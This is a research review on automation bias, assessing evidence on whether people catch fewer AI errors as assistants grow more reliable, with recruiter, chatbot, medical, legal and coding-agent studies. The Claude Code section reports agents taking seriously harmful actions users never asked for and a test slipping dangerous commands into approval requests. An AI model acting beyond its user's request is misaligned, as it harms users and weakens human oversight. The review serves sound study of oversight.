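|---|---|---|
| People usually use up only part of the added safety | Probably, but with less confidence | Checking can decline much further than ordinary driving did |
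| People respond most to changes they notice | Yes | Users see obvious errors disappear, but not whether hidden ones have |
| Changes in behaviour don't reveal the net effect | Yes | Users can check less while fewer errors escape, so researchers have to count escaped errors too |
| Fewer accidents need not mean fewer deaths | Yes | Minor and severe errors can change by different amounts, as ordinary and fatal crashes did with anti-lock brakes |
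| The offset from seat belts is small | No | A belt still protects a careless driver, but an assistant gives no protection against its own error |
| About a quarter of attentive supervisors hit the obstacle | Not the number | Drivers had about three seconds, while readers usually have minutes |
| People see a problem and leave it to the machine | Plausible but untested by the driving studies | The same expectation could lead a reader to accept an odd figure |
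| Attention declines over a month of use | Unknown | The driving groups were tiny, and people use assistants for many different tasks |
| Better automation makes supervisors miss more | Unknown | The track and month-long studies did not compare the same system at different levels of reliability |

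## Do people catch fewer AI errors when the AI is more reliable?

The trials of partly automated cars compared automation with ordinary driving rather than with less reliable automation, and most experiments on AI assistants don't vary reliability either. To learn whether reliability itself makes people miss errors, researchers have to give different groups assistants with different error rates and compare how they handle the same mistakes. More often, they plant wrong answers in one assistant's output and count how many people accept them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments by how researchers introduced the errors, such as giving people wrong answers to law-school admission problems or having an artificial customer invent a reply to an unanswerable question. Experiments like these measure how many errors people catch, often very few, but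 don't show whether people would catch even fewer with a more reliable assistant.

The experiments also use an AI that errs far more often than a good assistant does. At an error rate of 1%, a participant would have to review about a hundred outputs to see one error, and few participants stay that long. In most of the experiments below, the AI is wrong at least 15% of the time.

### Recruiters with a good AI and a worse one

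*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports the best-known experiment that does vary the AI's reliability. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates to interview. He told them to judge only mathematical ability, which the job required. He had built the applications from an international survey that included a maths test, so he knew the right answer for every candidate. The recruiters charged about $40 an hour and could earn up to $20 more for accuracy.

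Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters an AI that was always right, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. He told them how accurate their AI was. The AI's advice began with the fifth application. For the first twelve applications, recruiters learned after each decision whether it was correct. The results count only the last 32, for which they got no feedback.

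| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI followed its advice more often than those with the 75% accurate AI, and spent about 11 seconds less on each application. This is good evidence that they put in less effort, although both groups opened about the same number of parts of each application.

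The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The two groups' shares of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time if both AIs had the same effect (p = 0.52). The group with the worse AI scored higher on the measure that also counted confidence, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments).

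The benefit of the worse AI came mostly from experienced recruiters, who were more willing to overrule it. This willingness hurt them when the AI was perfect. Recruiters given the perfect AI wrongly overruled about 15% of its recommendations.

### How a better AI could lower accuracy

Dell'Acqua designed the experiment to test the theorem that a more accurate AI can make a person and an AI less accurate together. In the model, the AI gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1. A more accurate AI gives scores closer to 1 for good candidates and closer to 0 for bad ones. The recruiter uses the score to work out *P*, the probability that the candidate is good.

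The recruiter can then go along with the AI or study the application properly. Studying it uses up a fraction *C* of the value of a correct decision and always reveals the truth. Going along with the AI has an error risk of *P* or 1 − *P*, whichever is smaller. So studying is worthwhile only when *P* is between *C* and 1 − *C*.

If the AI's scores are pure noise, the recruiter studies every application and makes no mistakes. If the AI is perfect, the recruiter studies none and still makes no mistakes. Anywhere in between, the AI sometimes gives a confident score that is wrong, and the recruiter accepts it. As the AI improves from pure noise to perfect, joint accuracy therefore falls from 100% and then rises back to 100%. While accuracy is falling, a better AI leads to more mistakes.

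The theorem doesn't establish how deep the dip is or where it ends. Suppose half of the candidates are good and the effort of studying an application offsets a tenth of the value of a correct decision. Dell'Acqua's formulas then give these results per 1,000 candidates (the calculation is not in the paper).

| Accuracy of the AI alone | AI's errors | Applications studied | Catch rate | Escaped errors |
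|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 250 | 800 | 96% | 10 |
| 85% | 150 | 490 | 89% | 16 |
| 95% | 50 | 156 | 81% | 9 |
| 99% | 10 | 30 | 76% | 2 |

The catch rate falls all the way down the table. With these numbers, the total number of escaped errors rises until the AI is about 85% accurate, then falls. The recruiter gains even when more errors escape. Moving from the 75% AI to the 85% AI lets six more errors through but saves 310 studies, which are worth as much as 31 correct decisions.

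People do so well with a useless AI in this model because it assumes that studying an application always reveals the truth. Real recruiters working without AI got 28% of their decisions wrong. Dell'Acqua says the same tension would remain if effort improved accuracy without guaranteeing a correct answer, but joint accuracy would start lower and end higher. But if a person is less accurate than the AI even when trying hard, more effort may only lead them to overrule good advice.

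### Would the AI have done better alone?

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the recruiter experiment. Collins argues that recruiters with the better AI should have deferred to it more, and that an employer who wanted accuracy should have left the decisions to the AI. The better AI was right 85% of the time by itself, but recruiters' changes lowered that to 74.4%. Recruiters with the 75% AI barely changed its accuracy, getting 75.4% right.

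This is a strong objection to the popular version of the finding. In *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, Ethan Mollick says that recruiters with the good AI made worse decisions than those with a worse AI or none. But those with the good AI did slightly better than those with no AI, and that difference could also be chance.

Collins also points out that one group read that their AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other read that theirs had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The stated accuracy differed too, so nobody can tell which part of the description changed the recruiters' behaviour. The recruiters can't have learned much about the difference from practice, because over eight practice applications the better AI would make 1.2 errors on average and the worse one 2. Collins suspects that the difference in accuracy wouldn't appear in a repeat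 of the experiment, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

Dell'Acqua does not report catch rates, but the averages allow a rough estimate. When both answer yes or no, a recruiter agrees with the AI if both are right or both are wrong. The share of applications on which the recruiter corrected the AI is therefore

(recruiter's accuracy + AI's error rate − rate of agreement) ÷ 2.

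By this calculation, recruiters with the worse AI, which was wrong on 25% of applications, would have caught its errors on 23.7% of applications, or 95% of its errors. Recruiters with the better AI, which was wrong on 15%, would have caught its errors on 7.8%, or 52% of its errors. Missed errors would rise from about 1 per 100 applications with the worse AI to about 7 with the better one. But recruiters with the worse AI also rejected more correct recommendations, 23 per 100 applications compared with 18, so the two groups made almost the same number of wrong decisions.

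Recruiters who got only 72% right by themselves probably could not correct 95% of an AI's errors, and small inaccuracies in the averages would change the estimate considerably. Still, the calculation shows that final accuracy is a poor measure of vigilance. A group that checks more can catch many more errors but lose the benefit by changing outputs that were right.

### A good record and a wrong answer

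*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied an assistant's accuracy much more. In its first experiment, 123 students answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned it. Depending on the group, the chatbot was always right, right half the time or always wrong on the first four questions. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the chatbot always disagreed with the student.

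When the chatbot's fifth answer was wrong, 96% of the students who had seen it get every earlier answer right accepted it, compared with 71% of those who had seen it get half of them right. These groups had only 24 and 21 students, respectively.

In a second experiment without the feedback, the chatbot's earlier record no longer mattered. The chatbot changed the minds of about nine in ten students whether it had been right on all four earlier questions, two of them or none. Students seem to have trusted it from the start and seen nothing to weaken that trust.

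Those students had been unsure about the fifth question. In a third experiment, the fifth question was one the student had answered correctly and felt about 95% sure of, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows the share of students who kept their correct answer, which is the catch rate here.

| | Chatbot right four times before | Chatbot wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
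| Students learned the correct answers | 33% | 79% |
| Students did not | 62% | 52% |

With feedback, the better record led to a much lower catch rate. Without it, the difference was small enough to be chance. (Other students got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. Hints changed far fewer minds, but a good record made them more persuasive too, provided there was feedback.)

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in a chatbot starts high and falls when people see it make mistakes, and that success does little to raise it. The third experiment suggests that success also matters when people know the answers were correct. All the students in the left-hand column had received four correct answers, but those who knew the answers were correct gave up their own answer to the fifth question far more often. Those students had also learned that they were wrong about some questions they had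 felt sure of, which may have made them more willing to give up their answer.

This is the clearest evidence from a modern assistant that people catch a smaller share of errors when the assistant has a good record. It doesn't support the claim that more errors get through in total. Students let through an average of 0.67 wrong answers each from a chatbot that was right four times and then wrong. They would have let through 1.05 each from the always-wrong chatbot even if they had resisted all five of its answers as well as they resisted the last one.

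The contrast between an assistant that is always right and one that is always wrong is also more extreme than any choice users face. Someone whose assistant goes from 90% to 99% reliable sees a much smaller change, spread over many more outputs.

Other recent experiments also vary how often the AI is wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes a series of experiments in which Shaw and Nave secretly changed an AI's accuracy. It reports that people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and that neither payment for accuracy nor time pressure removed the pattern. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) compares people who have seen one, three or five errors, but it measures how much they bid to use the AI, not whether they notice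 its next mistake.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) gave people an AI lie detector that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. People wrongly rejected the AI's verdict when it confidently accused someone of lying, which is the opposite of complacency. Each person judged only ten statements, so someone with the better detector would have seen about one error.

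### How often people follow wrong advice

Experiments that test a single level of reliability leave little doubt that people often accept wrong advice, including in their own field. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

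*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show whether seeing them made the radiologists less careful. Sánchez adds that the AI was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The problem may not be specific to machines, because in another experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert.

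Experience protected readers better in a smaller experiment on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read twenty scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. The radiologists first saw five cases in which the AI was right. The AI then raised a false alarm on half of the twenty scans.

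Across all nine readers, the share of aneurysms found rose from 88% to 97% with AI, and reading took about a quarter less time. The three least experienced readers rated 63% of the falsely flagged spots as certainly clear when they worked alone, but only 23% when the AI had flagged them. The three most experienced rated 63% as certainly clear both times, which is evidence against the idea that people with an AI always get worse at catching its mistakes. But these mistakes were false alarms, which people also caught more often than misses in the monitoring experiments. Many of the radiologists trusted that the software was good at finding aneurysms and worried little about any it might miss.

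Marcoccia and colleagues studied how often people admit that they don't know something, a step that usually comes before checking. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, and people could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could ask one.

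In a later experiment, people answered 28% of the questions correctly without AI and 10% with it. Their average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. The results were similar whether people asked for the advice or it appeared automatically.

Marcoccia and colleagues also paid people 10 cents for each correct answer and took 10 cents for each wrong one. When they reminded people of this before every question, people asked the AI less often (4.5 times in six questions, down from 5.3) and got 16% right instead of 11%. So their dependence on the AI was partly a choice. They still did worse than people without AI, who got 27% right with the same payments. These experiments used an AI that was nearly always wrong, not a reliable one, so they can't show whether people would have been more careful with a worse assistant.

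The consultants whose times Lijo reanalysed took part in the best-known experiment in which an assistant failed at an unexpected moment. *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) summarises the experiment, which involved 758 people at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed 12% more of the work, 25% faster and to a much higher standard. On a business case that required combining a spreadsheet with interviews, GPT-4 users did worse than consultants without AI. GPT-4 users who had also received an overview of how to write prompts did worse still, and only 60.0% of them reached the right answer.

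MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* reports an average loss of 19 percentage points and warns that some wrong answers look credible. One error rate can't describe such an assistant, because it is excellent at one job and poor at another that looks no harder. However, different consultants worked on the two kinds of task, so none of them went from a run of good answers to a bad one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that GPT-4's successes made people miss its failure.

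### Fewer corrections with the same average

A large fall in the catch rate may not show in overall accuracy. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them about the behaviour of AI systems, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted. Some people worked alone, while others saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason.

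| | Without assistance | With Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Correct on questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

The average barely changed because people did 7.3 points better on the questions that Sonnet got right. Out of every 100 questions, Sonnet got about 35 wrong. People answered nearly 13 of those correctly without assistance, but only about 7 with it. Showing people several possible answers didn't help much. On one set of questions about whether a model was lying, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people picked the right one only 11% of the time.

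The result was similar for a different kind of assistance, in which Gemini split a task into parts and left the uncertain ones for people to complete. Accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, while average accuracy rose slightly. In practice, Gemini often completed nearly all the parts and left people to review its answers.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so assistance may not have caused the differences. On two sets of questions, the benchmark models had web search and the models that produced the suggestions did not, so the suggestions people saw could differ from the benchmark models' answers. Like most research on automation, the study compares having an AI with not having one.

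*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used a similar method and did not find the same fall. On 76 questions that the AI got wrong, people who saw its two best answers scored 5.3 points higher than people without help, a difference that could be due to chance. On 46 questions that it got right, they scored 17.4 points higher. The AI had low confidence on all of these questions. People still adopted its wrong answers more often than not, but the questions it got wrong may have been hard for anyone, which would leave little room for wrong answers from the AI to lower people's scores.

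### One correct task after a failure

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the study mentioned earlier in which participants felt confident while missing defects, also tested whether a visible failure makes people more alert. Each of the 36 participants supervised a coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and contained a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the requirements.

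People fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the defects they missed. The time they spent was a better indicator than their confidence of whether they had found the defect. They spent nearly 11 minutes on tasks where they found it and about 6 on those where they didn't. Better programmers found more defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

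Overall, seeing the agent fail made no difference to how many silent defects people found later, but the timing seemed to matter. People found the silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, and in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

If this is right, a failure makes people alert for one task, and a single success undoes the effect. Trust would then return much faster than in Lee and Moray's model of the pasteurisation plant, where it recovers gradually. This would also suggest that occasional small errors do little to keep people alert. But the second figure comes from only six people, and the difference only just reached significance in the test that allowed for such a small group (p = 0.046). The researchers also found this difference after the overall comparison had shown no effect.

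Two thirds of the agent's outputs in this experiment were faulty, but people still missed most of the silent defects. Evidently, people can miss errors even when an assistant is unreliable.

### When the total goes down

A Swedish breast-screening trial described by Sánchez comes closer than any of these experiments to measuring how many errors get through in total. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and had 44% less reading to do.

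The researchers also counted the cancers that screening had missed by recording those that appeared between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of an increase with AI. Standard screening missed about 26 of every 100 cancers, and screening with AI missed about 20.

This happened even though AI can make individual readers worse at finding the cancers it misses. In an experiment with ten British screening readers and 60 mammograms, also in Sánchez's review, the typical reader found 71% of the cancers the AI missed when working alone and 39% when using the AI. Both results can be true because an AI can help readers find more cancers than they miss by relying on it.

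The Swedish trial also offers a little evidence on severe errors. The AI group had fewer missed cancers that were invasive (75, compared with 89) or large (38, compared with 48). The trial did not measure deaths, and it compared AI with standard screening rather than a good AI with a better one. Still, if AI let more serious errors through, we would expect these numbers to be higher in the AI group.

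### Which claim does each study test?

| Study | What differed between the groups | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Dell’Acqua | AI 75% or 85% accurate | Effort clearly; catch rate and total escapes only through rough estimates |
| Jones and colleagues | AI's earlier answers right or wrong | Catch rate |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Right or wrong suggestions from the same AI | Catch rate at one level of reliability |
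| Kim and colleagues, Marcoccia and colleagues | With or without AI | Catch rate at one level of reliability |
| Shi and colleagues | With or without AI | Catch rate, compared with working alone |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Order of correct, faulty and visibly failing code | Catch rate just after a failure |
| Swedish screening trial | With or without AI | Total missed cancers and, tentatively, severe ones |

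None of these studies gives one group a good assistant and another group a better one, lets both groups form habits, and then tests them on the same rare, severe error. Such an experiment would be practical. Researchers could have professionals each review 200 outputs from their field over several days. One group's assistant would make an ordinary error in 10% of outputs and the other's in 1%. Near the end, both groups would receive the same severe error, and the researchers would not tell participants if they missed it.

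The researchers would need to describe the assistant identically to each group, to avoid the problem Collins found in the recruiter experiment. A third group, working without an assistant's track record to rely on, would show how many people could spot the severe error at all. The researchers should also record whether people opened the relevant source, to distinguish those who never checked it from those who checked but missed the error.

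If 60% of one group and 40% of the other caught the severe error, the researchers would need about 97 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Wages for the two groups would total about $52,000, at two minutes per output and the rate Dell'Acqua's recruiters charged.

The same experiment could test the claim about the total number of errors that get through by counting every error that users missed. In the part about severe errors, both assistants would make the same number by design, so if users caught a smaller share with the better assistant, a larger number of severe errors would get through. Researchers would need to audit assistants, rather than watch their users, to learn whether severe errors stay as common when an assistant improves.

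## What happens to checking and skill over months of real use?

Few experiments last long enough for people to form habits with an assistant. The companies that sell assistants can watch those habits form because their systems log what users approve, reject and interrupt. These logs cover far more people than any experiment, but nobody has planted known errors in the work, so researchers can't use them to calculate what share of errors users catch.

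### Approving more and interrupting more

The most detailed public figures are about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it asked users for permission before each action, such as editing a file or running a command, but they could let it act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

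That change may not mean that experienced users were less vigilant, because they also interrupted the agent more often. They stopped it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users (a turn is the stretch of work that follows one instruction). Users who approve every action seldom need to interrupt because they can refuse the next step, whereas users who let the agent run have to interrupt when it goes wrong. Letting it run can be the better way to supervise. A user who approves forty commands one by one may find each of them harmless and never notice that together they build the wrong program. Trying the program after the agent finishes gives the user a better chance of noticing.

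The figures don't show that experienced users catch more errors. Only about a third of interruptions supplied corrections or missing technical context, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steered new users towards approving each action. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusual, and many who disliked the agent have probably stopped using it by then.

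A rough record from Anthropic's own staff shows that, between August and December 2025, an agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have had less to correct, or may have missed more.

### Requests that people approve without reading

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That alone doesn't show carelessness, because if only one request in a hundred deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they don't approve everything out of habit. They seem to focus on the decisions that matter most, though someone can reject a plan because they want something different, without having found an error.

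Anthropic also tested how closely people read the requests. A research company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a practice environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

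So the catch rate fell by more than two thirds within a session. The share of commands that testers missed rose proportionally much less, from 83% to 95%, because it was already high. People who approve without reading also get through requests faster, so they may be overrepresented among testers who reached fifty requests. The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. Anthropic published the result to promote an automated check that replaces most requests and blocked 89% of the same commands.

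Anthropic's records also show that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The manual sessions may have involved riskier work, though, because Anthropic advises people to review changes to important live systems themselves.

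The automated check became the default for many users in August 2026, so fewer people now see these requests. Users can still review plans and test finished work, but both can miss errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Someone who relies on both assumptions will miss errors that the agent makes while carrying out a good plan, unless the tests cover them.

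### What people say about their checking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 tasks they had done with AI. People reported less critical thinking about a task when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do it, and more when they were more confident in their own.

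This fits the idea that trust reduces checking, but the survey took place only once, so it can't show that growing trust made anyone check less. People may also trust AI most with easy tasks, which need little thought anyway. Reported effort is also a poor guide to performance, as the mammogram experiment by Kunar and colleagues showed.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey of business leaders. About half said they already saw AI eroding skills, and more than 60% expected this to become a real threat within three to five years. Few of them had probably tested what their staff could do without AI, so the survey is better evidence of concern than of lost skill.

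### Invented cases in court

Written court decisions provide a public record of AI errors that lawyers missed, because judges often mention the invented cases they find in filings. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers for a man suing an airline in New York cited several cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. In 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

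Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of such decisions from around the world, which contained more than 500 by late 2025. Evidently, people don't always check, even when looking up a case takes minutes and a lawyer who cites a false one risks a fine and public embarrassment.

A rising count doesn't show that lawyers are becoming less careful, though, because they are also using AI more. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in a year, 20% of the drafts contain an invented case, and lawyers catch 99% of those drafts. Then 20 briefs with invented cases reach the courts. A few years later, lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs, using a better assistant that invents a case in only 5% of drafts. If they still catch 99%, 50 get through. The count has more than doubled, even though the risk per brief has fallen by three quarters. If lawyers had also become more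 careful and missed half as large a share, the count would still have risen to 25.

The count includes only the invented cases that opponents and judges catch, so it also depends on how hard they look. They now know to look for such cases, so they probably catch more of those that get through.

The assistants in the early cases were not reliable either. *Mata* involved a general-purpose chatbot, and *The Institutional Window* cites research in which such models gave false answers to 58% to 88% of legal questions. In a separate evaluation, two specialist legal tools gave false answers to 17% and 33% of questions. Cases like *Mata* therefore show people missing the errors of a poor assistant, which could have happened even if no run of good answers had made them less careful.

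### The practice that automation takes away

Checking also depends on skill, which can fade even in someone who still checks conscientiously. In 1983, Bainbridge called one version of this problem an irony of automation. The machine takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to handle failures. But the routine work was also the operator's practice, so the better the machine is, the less prepared the operator will be when it fails.

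People lose some skills more than others. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) describes research by Casner and Schooler on airline pilots. The pilots had kept their hand-flying skills well, but had become worse at mental tasks that the automation had fully taken over. By analogy, a programmer who reviews an agent's code all day might stay good at reading code while getting worse at working out why a program fails.

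Programmers now seem to get less of that second kind of practice. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, but only 20% of those on how to do it. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, partly because people used the agent more for other work, such as writing and data analysis.

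Expertise seems to matter when a session goes wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with an expert user ended in a verifiable success, compared with 4% of those with a novice. (Claude rated users' expertise from the transcripts, partly by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so some of this link may be built in.)

People can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers used AI to learn a new software library. They were only slightly faster on average, and were then worse at reading and debugging code without help. In another experiment, school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems but scored lower than their classmates once they lost access to it. These experiments suggest that AI assistance can hinder beginners' learning, but they don't show that experts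 lose skills they already have.

### Unaided colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help spot adenomas in late 2021. After that, whether a colonoscopy used AI depended on its date. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

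The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The AI may not have caused it. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the number of adenomas, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. All the doctors started using AI at about the same time, so there was no comparison group to show whether something else changed over the winter. *The Institutional Window* notes that other researchers have disputed the causal reading, and that the study now has a correction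 that restores a factor missing from its analysis.

The fall also didn't extend to the most dangerous growths. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, and they found cancer in 0.8% of patients before and 1.2% after. There is no sign here that severe misses became more common, but the numbers are small, and the confidence interval for advanced adenomas includes a fall in detection of about half.

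If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have changed how they looked for growths rather than lost their skill, since three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 27 years. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who get used to AI may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on other parts of the examination, such as exposing hidden areas. Another letter printed with it cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when AI was on, as if they were waiting for it to mark something. A doctor who kept that habit on days without AI would miss more growths, but could change the habit much faster than relearn a lost skill. In a published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors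 said they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive answers.

Patients as a whole could have benefited even if the AI caused the entire fall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If AI raised that share by 8.1 points when it was on and lowered it by 6 when it was off, doctors would find adenomas in more patients overall as long as they used it in at least 43% of examinations. The true gain may be smaller, because the doctors in those trials may also have become worse at working without AI, which would make AI look better by comparison.

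### Does the effect last?

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
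|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first stage and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it.

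The two results conflict less than they seem to. After using AI, the experienced Norwegian doctors' odds of finding a polyp were somewhere between 24% lower and 12% higher. The Polish doctors' odds of finding an adenoma were an estimated 11% to 47% lower, after adjustment. A fall of perhaps 15% or 20% would fit both results, though the studies measured slightly different things.

Other studies are more reassuring. Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection rates held up over three years of using AI, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues caution, though, that doctors may improve over that long a period anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did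 better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies. Sánchez's review, published in October 2026, found only one study with direct evidence that AI had eroded doctors' skills, the Polish one.

### Does a better AI demand more practice?

Singh and colleagues turn Bainbridge's irony into a formula. In their model, a worker does a task less well than an AI but has to take over when the AI fails. The worker is actively involved in a share *h* of the work and leaves the rest to the AI. Three other quantities matter:

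- π (pi) is the AI's failure rate, meaning how often the worker has to do the task alone.
- φ (phi) is how fast an involved worker learns.
- γ (gamma) is how fast skill fades when the AI does the work.

The worker gains skill in proportion to φπ*h*, because failures provide the practice, and loses it in proportion to γ(1 − *h*). Skill stays level when the two are equal, which happens when

*h* = γ/(φπ + γ).

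As the AI fails less often, π falls and the required share rises. *The Institutional Window* calls this the "reliability paradox" and applies it to several occupations. For radiology, it assumes φ is 0.40, γ is 0.45 and the AI fails in 10% of cases. A radiologist would then have to stay involved in 0.45/(0.04 + 0.45), or 92%, of cases. If the AI failed in only 1% of cases, the share would be 99%, and the AI would save almost no work. The inputs are rough guesses, and the high value of γ rests partly on the disputed Polish study.

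The result depends far more on the assumption that people learn only from failures. Suppose that working through a case the AI gets right also teaches something, and let *w* be how much it teaches compared with a failure. The formula becomes

*h* = γ/(φ[π + *w*(1 − π)] + γ).

The table keeps the radiology values of φ and γ.

| AI's failure rate | Only failures teach (*w* = 0) | Correct cases teach a tenth as much (*w* = 0.1) | Half as much (*w* = 0.5) | Just as much (*w* = 1) |
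|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79% | 75% | 63% | 53% |
| 10% | 92% | 86% | 67% | 53% |
| 1% | 99% | 91% | 69% | 53% |

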